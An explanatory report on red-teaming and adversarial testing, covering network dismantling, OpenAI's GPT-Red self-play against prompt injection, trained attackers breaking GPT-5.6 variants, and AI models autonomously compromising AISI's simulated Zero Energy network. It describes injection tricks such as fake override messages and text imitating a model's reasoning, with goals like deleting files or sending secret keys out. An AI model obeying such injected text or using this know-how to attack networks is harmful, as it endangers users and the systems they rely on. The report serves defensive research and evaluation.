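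The attacker can still influence the burden on the remaining nodes. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* gives an example of naive repair in which one node gains three links over three deletions. An attacker could try to keep adding links to such a node through further deletions until it fails. DASH limits this too, because no node ever gains more than 2 log n links, where n is the original number of nodes. With the logarithm to base 2, that is about 40 links in a network of a million nodes. Saia and Trehan prove that no algorithm can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

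The guarantee assumes that the network can add links freely and has time to do so after every deletion. An attacker that deletes a node and all its neighbours at once leaves no neighbours to carry out the repair. Links may also be limited. In *Effective Self-Healing Networks against Attacks or Disasters in Resource Allocation Control* (2020), the healer can add only a set fraction of the links that the removed nodes had, and it uses them to form rings around the gaps. If 100 removed nodes had six links each and the fraction is 10%, the healer has 60 links to place. With so few, it may have to leave some pieces disconnected, so the attacker's choice of nodes matters again.

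### Hiding links from the attacker

A defender can also hide part of the network without changing it. Suppose the attacker of the seven-node line can't see one of its six links, the one between nodes 4 and 5. The attacker then sees a line of four nodes and a line of three. Removing any one of nodes 1 to 4 seems to leave a largest piece of three nodes, but the largest piece would actually have 6, 5, 4 or 3 nodes respectively. The attacker therefore can't tell that node 4 is the best one to remove and node 1 is one of the worst.

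*Deep Learning for Network Attack and Defense* (Lanctot and Cornelius, 2024) models hiding links as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. The defender hides a limited number of links, and then an attacker trained by deep reinforcement learning tries to dismantle the network.

Choosing which links to hide worked better than hiding them at random, especially when the defender could hide only a few. But the benefit grew more slowly than the number of hidden links. *Network Attack and Defense*, a later account of the same work, reports that the attacker did better than random removal until the defender had hidden nearly all the structure. The attacker could therefore still largely infer a network's weak points from the visible links.

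The result doesn't show that the attacker needed training to infer them. Random removal is a weak baseline, and recomputed degree or CoreHD might also have found many of the weak points from the same visible links. Police often face the same problem even without a deliberate defender. Lambiotte (2025) notes that surveillance of large criminal groups often misses critical communications, so any plan to attack such a group starts from an incomplete map of it.

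#### Fake links in teams of AI agents

For a team of AI agents, the network is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. An attacker who knows this pattern can identify agents that have special privileges or collect the other agents' work. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to protect the pattern by adding false links instead of hiding real ones.

The attacker has obtained the agents' messages, in order, and tries to work out which agents were communicating. The defense has some agents send fake messages that fit the task but are meant not to affect the answer. It generates candidate messages, tests how much each would change the receiving agent's response, and adds the least disruptive first. After each addition, it reruns the whole team and stops if the team's answers have changed too much.

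Cheung and colleagues measured the attacker's success with an F1 score, which combines the share of guessed links that are real with the share of real links the attacker finds, and is 1 when every link is guessed correctly with no false guesses. If a team has ten links and the attacker guesses ten, six of them correctly, the score is 0.6.

| Method of working out the links | F1 without fake links | F1 with fake links |
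|---|---|---|
| CIA, which looks for related meanings in agents' outputs | Over 0.87 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the messages | Over 0.62 | Below 0.38 |

When an attacker who knew about the defense tried to filter out suspicious messages before guessing, CIA's score fell further, to about 0.5, because the filters also discarded many genuine messages. Adding three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens and reduced the score by 30%. Adding three more used about another 1,000 tokens but reduced the score by only a further 16%.

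The team's work suffered little. For a coding team built with MetaGPT, the share of programs that passed their tests went from 73.4% to 73.3%. On hard science questions, accuracy fell by about two percentage points when the team had a star shape, with one central agent, and the researchers couldn't rule out a meaningful loss there.

They didn't test whether attacks on key agents become less effective, which is what matters most for safety. An attacker can find an important agent without identifying every link. In a star-shaped team, for example, it could get several links wrong and still pick out the centre. Lanctot and Cornelius's results also suggest that partial knowledge can be enough, although they studied a different kind of network. In the simulation by Passaro and colleagues, attackers typically needed about six times as many agents at random positions as at the hubs. Hiding the hubs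 completely could therefore mean that an attacker needs many more agents, but nobody has yet shown that fake links can hide them that well.

### Blocking routes

*The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who blocks certain steps of a cyberattack in advance. Its network draws on 1,031 reports about 170 hacking groups and 50 campaigns. Each of the 1,110 nodes is a hacking technique, and each of the 6,653 links joins two techniques that attackers have used one after the other. A ransomware attack starts at one of 12 entry techniques, such as phishing, and succeeds if it reaches the node for encrypting the victim's data.

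An exact calculation showed that the defender must block at least 25 techniques to cut every route. The researchers also used optimised sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 techniques for defenders who can't afford all 25. They compared two attackers, neither of which knew which techniques were blocked:

- The baseline attacker chooses each step at random, favouring steps that real attackers have often taken. It can retry and turn back, but forgets everything between attacks.
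- The trained attacker uses Q-learning over 1,000 attacks. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and loses 50 for hitting a blocked technique and 0.1 for each ordinary step.

Neither attacker ever succeeded when all 25 techniques were blocked. When fewer were blocked, the trained attacker succeeded considerably more often than the other one, and it learned to take shorter routes.

This comparison uses the same defenses for both attackers, but it doesn't test the trained attacker against a good fixed rule. The trained attacker benefits from remembering which techniques were blocked in earlier attacks. An ordinary program could list those techniques and calculate the shortest route around them without reinforcement learning. The test may also understate what the trained attacker had learned, because about 37% of its moves were still random at the end. That rate started at 100% and was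 multiplied by 0.999 after each attack.

The set of 25 techniques that blocks every route shares only three with the best set of 20. A defender who starts with the best 20 and later adds five more won't get a complete block. Braunstein and colleagues found the same for good sets of nodes to remove.

The blocked techniques stayed the same in all these trials, so what the trained attacker had learned remained useful. Shin and colleagues plan to study how often a defender should change the blocked techniques to disrupt the attacker's learning.

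### A simulated company with nobody on guard

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier test network, and its builders didn't deliberately plant a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

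The models began with access to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and had to take control of the company's research systems. Given only this goal, they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (all medians). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended.

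The company's computers ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was there to investigate alerts, lock accounts or disconnect machines. AISI had acknowledged that its earlier test networks also lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence that these models can find a way through a well-secured network when nobody responds. It doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed them, whether they could have worked quietly enough to avoid detection, or whether they could have found another way in after losing access.

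Human red-teaming shows how much a response can matter. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes exercises that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran at two organisations. At the water organisation, three people clicked on a malicious link, and defenders isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took over five hours, so such a team would have plenty of time to respond if the attack set off an alert that someone recognised.

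That condition often fails. At the other organisation, in the government sector, security staff received alerts about the attack but did nothing, partly because they had thousands of false alarms. Even at the water organisation, when insiders gave the red team a fresh starting point, the team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the defenders detected it again.

AI defenders have had equally mixed results. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) report that in their earlier work, AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55% compared with undefended networks. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells one of the defender models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes both extremes. One defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. In another test, the defender changed no passwords,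 left the monitoring settings as they were and locked itself out, and the attacker did as well as it had with no defender.

In *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker compromised the simulated company network in all ten experiments. On a simulated military network, the defender stopped it or reached a stalemate in all ten. Neither the choice of hacking group nor the choice of defender model changed these results, so the network's design probably mattered more. The experiments lasted only about 6 hours. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker had needed about 4 hours to take over the whole company network and about 48 for the military one. The researchers don't think more time would have helped, because the attackers on the military network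 were repeating the same scans and no longer trying anything new.

Adding a defender can create a new weakness. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the tool the defender used to manage and monitor its machines, and controlled the machines through it.

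## What changes when the AI under attack is trained on the attacks?

A company that trains its model on successful attacks has to find out whether the training made the model more secure in general or only against those attacks. A small example shows how different these outcomes can be.

Suppose an attacker knows two attacks, A and B, and the owner can train the model to resist either one. Each attack succeeds 10% of the time against a model trained to resist it and 80% of the time against a model trained to resist the other.

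| | Defense against A | Defense against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 80% |
| Attack B | 80% | 10% |

If the owner has chosen the defense against A, a tester who reruns A will report a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who is free to switch will use B and succeed 80% of the time. The owner may then retrain the model against B and lose the defense against A, so the attacker will go back to A. This cycle can repeat forever, and a test of the latest patch will give 10% each time even though an attacker who has had time to switch succeeds 80% of the time.

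The owner can do better by picking one of the two defenses at random for each conversation, with equal chances. Both attacks then succeed 45% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. If the attacker chooses between its attacks in the same way, the owner can't gain by switching either, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium. With these two defenses, 45% is the lowest attack success rate the owner can guarantee, so it is a better measure of the model's security than the 10% from the fixed test.

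A third defense, trained on both attacks at once, could improve on that. If it held each attack to 20%, the owner would always use it. But a real attacker may find a third attack that this defense doesn't cover. Retraining makes lasting progress only if it also helps against attacks that weren't used in training.

### Cyber defenders that have met only a script

Some researchers train programs to defend simulated company networks, for example by restoring machines that an attacker has taken over. They test these defenders almost exclusively against attackers that follow a fixed script, which is like testing them only against attack A.

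*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against five such defenders, four in a simulator called CAGE 4 and one in another called CyberWheel. Each attacker consists of three language models: one summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a planner chooses a strategy, and a coder turns the strategy into a Python program that runs the whole attack. Only the planner learns, earning rewards for steps such as gaining control of a machine and losing points for failed actions. The defenders stay fixed throughout.

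For CAGE 4, the table shows how much more the defenders lost, on average, than they did against the script. For CyberWheel, it shows the defender's score, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Attacker | Extra loss in CAGE 4 | Defender's score in CyberWheel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | – | 4,575 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 36% | −66 |
| Language models, planner untrained | 183% | 2,108 |
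| Language models, planner trained | 628% | 36 |

In CAGE 4, the defenders lost about seven times as much to the trained planner as to the script. The gain from training may be larger than the table shows, because the untrained planner's results exclude programs that crashed, while the trained planner's include them.

Training an attacker isn't enough by itself, though. The ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker, which chose one action at a time instead of writing a program, did only a third as much damage as the script against one CAGE 4 defender. But in CyberWheel it did slightly better than the trained planner.

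One of the planner's discoveries explains how a defender can do well against a scripted attacker and then fail against a trained one. The CyberWheel defender relies on decoys, fake machines that waste an attacker's time. The scripted attacker keeps falling for them, but the trained planner's program gives up on a machine after repeated failures, so the decoys stop working.

### Go programs that lost again after retraining

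*Trident* does not show how the defenders would do if they trained against the new attacker. Researchers have tried this kind of training in the board game Go, where a program either wins or loses, so nobody has to judge the result.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games. It didn't play Go well in general, but it could trick KataGo into serious blunders. In its best-known attack, it let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

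Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three remedies. They trained KataGo on hand-made positions that show the attack, alternated over several rounds between training a new attacker and training the defender against it, and replaced KataGo's neural network with a different design. Some of these remedies stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

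Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring trick. The retrained programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of it without learning to judge rings correctly. Go should also be an easy case for the defender, since the rules never change and the program is already superhuman in ordinary play.

### How GPT-Red trains with its targets

In GPT-Red's self-play, the two sides didn't take turns to learn, as they had in the Go experiments. OpenAI describes the loop in seven steps:

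1. The training system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal, such as making the defender delete files or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
4. The system checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
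5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from there.
6. It works out the rewards, usually by checking whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two-by-two example is zero-sum, but the rewards in step 6 usually aren't. If the defender refuses to do anything, the attacker earns no reward, but neither does the defender, because it hasn't finished its task. This gives the defender a reason to ignore the attack and keep working.

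OpenAI studied how the two sides develop in smaller experiments, where the attacker had to make the defender break an instruction from a more trusted source. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist its current method, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker found simple tricks early, such as a fake message that claims to override earlier instructions, and more elaborate ones only later, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

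### Progress or a circle?

Dips and recoveries would also appear if the two sides were only cycling through the same strategies, as in the two-by-two example. Pairing attackers from one stage of training with defenders from another can reveal such cycling. In the example, an attacker that had returned to A would succeed only 10% of the time against the owner's first defense, which resists A.

OpenAI ran this kind of test with saved versions of both models. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including the early ones. The attacker was therefore adding to its abilities, not just cycling through the same few attacks, at least on the one kind of task tested.

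The defender's resistance on tests outside its training rose fairly steadily too. OpenAI also trained defenders against two attackers that never learned, only one of which could test its drafts. The defender that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. Training an attacker can therefore be worthwhile even if an untrained one finds plenty of failures, because a defender improves more by practicing against the trained one.

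The choice of opponents matters as much here as the choice of training networks did for MIND, the node-removal agent. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became good at breaking that defender but did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. Self-play against a single defender often narrowed the attacker in the same way.

OpenAI therefore added more defenders, preferably ones that resist different attacks. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed models, and OpenAI then tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed on the other models, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This variety is useful for training, but it also means a company can't assume its model is safe just because attacks found for another model fail on it.

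### What GPT-5.6 had already seen

GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, then wrote attacks that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. It could test drafts of those attacks on GPT-5.6, but it was never trained against that model.

OpenAI tested the result in several ways, which overlap with GPT-5.6's training to different degrees.

| Test | Shared with GPT-5.6's training | New in the test | Result |
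|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | The attacks, because training used only the weaker half | 50–89% resisted |
| Datasets kept out of training | General areas, such as web search | The tasks and scenarios | 50–89% resisted |
| Coding agents | Attacks hidden in files and tool results | The whole area of work | 50–89% resisted |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 challenge | The attacker | The scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
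| People's attacks from the 2025 challenge | Tool use and some of the same tricks | The attackers and scenarios | 100% resisted |

The range of 50–89% covers the first three kinds of test together. Those tests are hard partly by design. For the first kind, OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and kept the rest for testing.

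A company can learn the least about future attackers from the perfect score against people's attacks, because that score comes from a fixed test, like rerunning attack A. OpenAI's program recorded one attack as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grade was wrong.

GPT-Red could revise its attacks, so the figure of under 4% is more informative, but it is a rate per attempt. At that rate, ten independent attempts would break up to about a third of the scenarios. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it adds to the model in its products, so real attackers should find those products harder to break.

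Resistance to particular kinds of attack improved greatly. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, failed against 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user's side of the chat.

Gains were smaller against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had trained on less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol resisted 91% of a stored set of injections in search and tool use, up from 70% for GPT-5.4. Against jailbreaks spread over several messages, it did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had relatively little training on jailbreaks and long conversations, so this is roughly what we would expect if a model mostly learns to resist the kinds of attack it trains on.

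OpenAI used the same approach for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of indirect attacks, which arrive through material the model reads, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also dropped two older sets of injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

OpenAI used a better kind of test for jailbreaks. Half of the stored attacks came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, and Astra still refused most of them. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could change their approach during a conversation. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from those it used in training.

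### New attackers against retrained models

The two-by-two example suggests that training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with Terra and Luna, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. Their attacker was a small open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, and it learned only from whether its attacks worked.

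The table compares their results with OpenAI's own figures for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports those figures from an update to the system card.

| Attacker and measure | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, per attempt | 2.94% | 3.32% |
| New attacker trained only on the model itself, within ten attempts | 0% | 0% |
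| New attacker after practice on easier models, per attempt | 69.6% | 18.3% |
| New attacker after practice on easier models, within ten attempts | 93.8% | 45.0% |

OpenAI's tests made Luna look slightly more resistant than Terra, but the new attacker broke Luna far more often than Terra. A ranking of models by their resistance to one attacker may therefore not hold for another. The size of the gap between the two studies is harder to interpret, because they used different tasks and the models were set to reason less in the outside test than in OpenAI's published GPT-Red experiments. On a second set of tasks not used in its training, the new attacker's success rate per attempt was lower, at 41.7% against Luna and 10.4% against Terra.

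The zeros in the second row came from a failed training run, but they could be mistaken for evidence that the model under attack is secure. The small model never had a first success to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, reports a similar problem. The trained attacker PISmith earned no reward against most of the models and defenses in the study, and the paper does not treat this as evidence that they are robust.

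Yin and colleagues also trained an attacker on version 1.2 of Meta's model Muse Spark, where it succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of cases. Meta then released version 1.3 and said it resisted prompt injections better. Without further training, the attacker still succeeded against the new version in 73.9% of cases.

The attacker trained on Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 95.4% of cases on a DeepSeek model it had never trained on, compared with 45.0% on Terra itself. OpenAI's training may account for part of that difference, although the two models differ in many other ways. The same attacker reached 87.1% on a model protected by SecOPD, a defense designed to withstand attackers that adapt.

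#### Stronger search instead of new training

An attacker can get past a retrained model without changing its own weights. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that test attacks, share notes and look at one another's best attempts. When a search succeeds, the system can save the method for later searches.

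The Google DeepMind researchers note that stored attacks written by people now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their agents could still find working injections, including against models that had seemed robust on public tests. Every target was less resistant to more capable attacker models. A test result may therefore become outdated as attackers improve, even if the target stays the same.

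In most tests, the attacker wants something plainly harmful, such as stolen data. After training, a model may resist these attacks because it recognises the harm, but still follow instructions from a stranger's document. Kurakin and colleagues therefore gave the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's request. In one example, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs.

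Steps that seem too mild to count as attacks can do damage together. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, but combined they amount to ransomware. A company that trains its model only on openly harmful injections may leave it vulnerable to such combinations.

### Did the models just learn to refuse?

A model that refuses everything is very hard to attack. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and found the model's normal abilities unaffected. This is plausible, because the reward for finishing the user's task should discourage refusals during self-play, but OpenAI's announcement gives no numbers.

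OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and gives safer answers to harmful requests. Those tests used requests on sensitive topics. A more relevant check for prompt injection would use documents whose instructions the user wants the model to follow, such as the installation steps in a software manual. A model that has become too likely to ignore instructions in outside text would fail this check even if it answered every sensitive question well.

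In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a defender against jailbreaks more for a safe, helpful answer than for a refusal. An unsafe answer receives −1, a plain refusal 0, and an answer that is both safe and helpful +1.

Tan and colleagues also train an evaluator model to tell these three kinds of answer apart. They train the attacker, the defender and the evaluator in turn. The evaluator learns from labels chosen by majority vote among several other models. The attacker starts from 200 harmful requests and nine ways to disguise them. Its reward depends on success against several models, with a penalty for repetition. A bonus for keeping the original meaning reduces the incentive to swap a harmful request for a harmless one.

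Both the attackers and the defenders improved. The largest attacker, with 14 billion parameters, raised its success rate against a fixed copy of the model Qwen3-8B from 22% to 68%. Attacks from JailBreakBench, a public test, succeeded against the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. The attacker was tested against models that weren't learning and the defender against public collections of attacks, so these figures can't be compared and don't show how the final defender would do against the final attacker.

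The defenders kept most of their general ability. The table gives scores for the largest one before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.7 | 85.7 |

The smallest defender lost about two points in mathematics and the middle one gained nearly three, so training against attacks evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at reasoning. But almost nothing in these tests looks dangerous, so a model could keep its scores and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about a lethal dose.

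## What does a search for failures say about how safe a system is?

An attack that works proves that a system has a weakness, but one that fails proves much less, because a stronger attacker, or the same one with more time, might have succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some red-teaming serves only as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

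A search that finds no failures proves little about how safe a system is. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained three attackers, each with a different learning algorithm, to steer two simulated ships into a third that had an automatic collision-avoidance system. In one traffic case, two attackers caused a collision and the other didn't. In another, the target ship was so fast that only one attacker turned sharply enough to hit it, so a tester using either of the other two would have found no collision in that case.

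In two other cases, all three attackers failed, but the researchers could explain why. The attacking ships were too far away, too slow or unable to cross the target's path in time. This explanation is better evidence of safety than the three failed searches, because it applies to anyone steering the same ships from the same positions.

### How close is an attack to the worst one?

On a small network, a computer can find the smallest set of nodes whose removal reaches a target by trying every set. This is easy for the eleven-node network, which has only 2^11 = 2,048 sets, and the result shows how many unnecessary removals each method makes. If the order of removals also matters, the number of possibilities grows much faster. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) considers removing links instead of nodes, and notes that testing every order is feasible only in "ultra-small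 networks". The eleven-node network has 22 links, which an attacker can remove in about 10^21 different orders.

On a large network, testers have to rely on bounds. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of removals needed. If CoreHD reaches the target with 1,070 removals, the best attack needs 1,070 or fewer. Hu and colleagues therefore treat each method's result as an upper limit on the network's real margin of safety. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018) derives an upper bound on the cost of an attack from the cost of cutting the network in two.

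A lower bound is harder to prove because the argument must cover every possible attack. On the line of seven nodes, suppose the attacker wants to leave no piece larger than two. Nodes 1 to 3 form a connected group of three, and so do nodes 4 to 6. The attacker must remove at least one node from each group, so any successful attack needs at least two removals. Removing nodes 3 and 5 achieves the goal with two, so no attack can do it with fewer.

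The same argument is nearly useless on a network of 10,000 nodes with a target of 10%. Each group would need 1,001 nodes, so at most nine groups fit. The highest minimum the argument can prove is therefore nine removals, far below CoreHD's 1,070.

Integer programming can also give a bound. It represents each node by a variable that is 1 if the attacker removes the node and 0 if not. Finding the exact answer can take exponential time, but solving a relaxed version that allows fractions is quick and gives a bound. *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks* (2012) proposes this for a different measure of damage and warns that the bound would often be loose. The optimum of about 17.5% that Braunstein and colleagues calculated is a much closer benchmark, but it is a theoretical estimate for one kind of random network.

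Testers can't reliably estimate a network's safety from a simple measurement instead of searching for failures. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, differences in how evenly links were spread among the nodes explained 95% of the variation in difficulty across different kinds of random network, but only 25% within a single kind.

No comparable measure is in general use for language models. A tester can tell which of two attackers found more failures, but not how close the better one came to finding the worst failure the model could produce.

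### What more attempts do to a 4% success rate

Suppose an attack works 4% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.96^25, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. With 100 attempts, it is 98%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

Attempts are rarely independent, partly because some scenarios are easier to break than others. The table shows three ways 100 scenarios could average a 4% success rate.

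| Chance of success per attempt | Scenarios broken after 1 attempt each | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in every scenario | 4 | 64 | 98 |
| 40% in ten scenarios, 0% in the rest | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% in four scenarios, 0% in the rest | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A tester who makes one attempt per scenario can't tell these cases apart. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Except at the highest temperatures, the success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20%. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

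Attempts also depend on one another when the attacker learns from them. GPT-Red tests and revises its drafts, so its later attempts can be more likely to succeed than its first. An attacker that keeps rewording the same bad idea may gain almost nothing from extra attempts.

The formula also shows how much a tester can conclude from a failed search. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, since a run of 100 failures would then happen about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this cautious estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

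### Looking for the likeliest failure

Node removal is a search for the worst failure, but the worst failure may be too improbable to matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failures are almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driving system to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore trains an agent to find the most probable path to a failure.

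The agent controls the uncertain things around the system, such as wind, sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres. A statistical model gives the probability of each disturbance x in each situation s, written p(x | s). The agent's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s).
- If the simulation ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the simulation ends without a failure, it loses points for the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft were at their closest.

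The reward uses logarithms because probabilities multiply along a path, while rewards add up. Suppose one path to a crash needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs two with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first path and −8.3 for the second, so the agent prefers the first, which is four times as likely. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first looks for any failure and then for a more likely one.

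#### Aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers couldn't see the program's internal state, so they used a tree search that chose the simulator's random numbers and returned more often to choices that had led to high rewards. The search started afresh for each encounter.

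The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. With the same computing time, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one.

The search was designed to cause failures, so the 18% is not a collision risk. Lee and colleagues also cite a separate test of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had a failure probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for the older system, TCAS. Random simulation finds rare failures slowly, but unlike the search, it can estimate how often failures happen.

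The most likely path to failure is also only as realistic as the model used to find it. Some failures in the study began when a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulator did not include.

#### Cars and other systems

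Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They reported that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network, needed far fewer simulator steps than tree search. But they had multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to account for the number of runs needed for confidence in its result. The third column of the table removes this factor of 100.

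| Scenario | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, per run | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million |

A single run of tree search took much less computation than one of deep reinforcement learning in the second scenario, but more in the other two. Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search did in all three.

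The pedestrian was to blame for the collisions in the first and third scenarios, so the car's designers had nothing to fix there. The second exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) describe a general problem with the method, which tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures.

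*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes a shift across the field from finding any failure to finding varied and meaningful ones. *Dynasto* (2026), for example, gives its attacker 30 points for a valid collision. After an invalid one, it subtracts a fifth of the amount by which the gap between the cars fell short of a safe distance.

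*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists flight-management systems and language models among the method's newer uses. It also notes that stress tests can't guarantee a system's performance, because they may not cover every scenario.

The experiments on aircraft, crosswalks and ships did not compare the search with scenarios written by experts. *CART* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models, testing an adaptive search against the replay of stored prompts. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models were especially sensitive to the search, while Claude remained comparatively robust. The search ran most of its tests on two kinds of failure that kept producing useful variants, but a third kind, in which the model revealed its identity, had the highest failure rate. The number of tests run on a kind of failure therefore does not show how common it is in real use.

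### What makes a contest between testers fair?

A fair comparison of two testing methods needs the same definition of a failure for both. Haq and colleagues had reported that MORLOT, a learned tester for self-driving cars, beat random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found that a setting in the program had favoured MORLOT. MORLOT got credit for any collision the simulator's sensors detected, while random testing got credit only if the calculated distance between the objects fell to zero, which often didn't happen even when they collided.

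The table shows the average number of safety violations each tester found in four hours, over 20 runs.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

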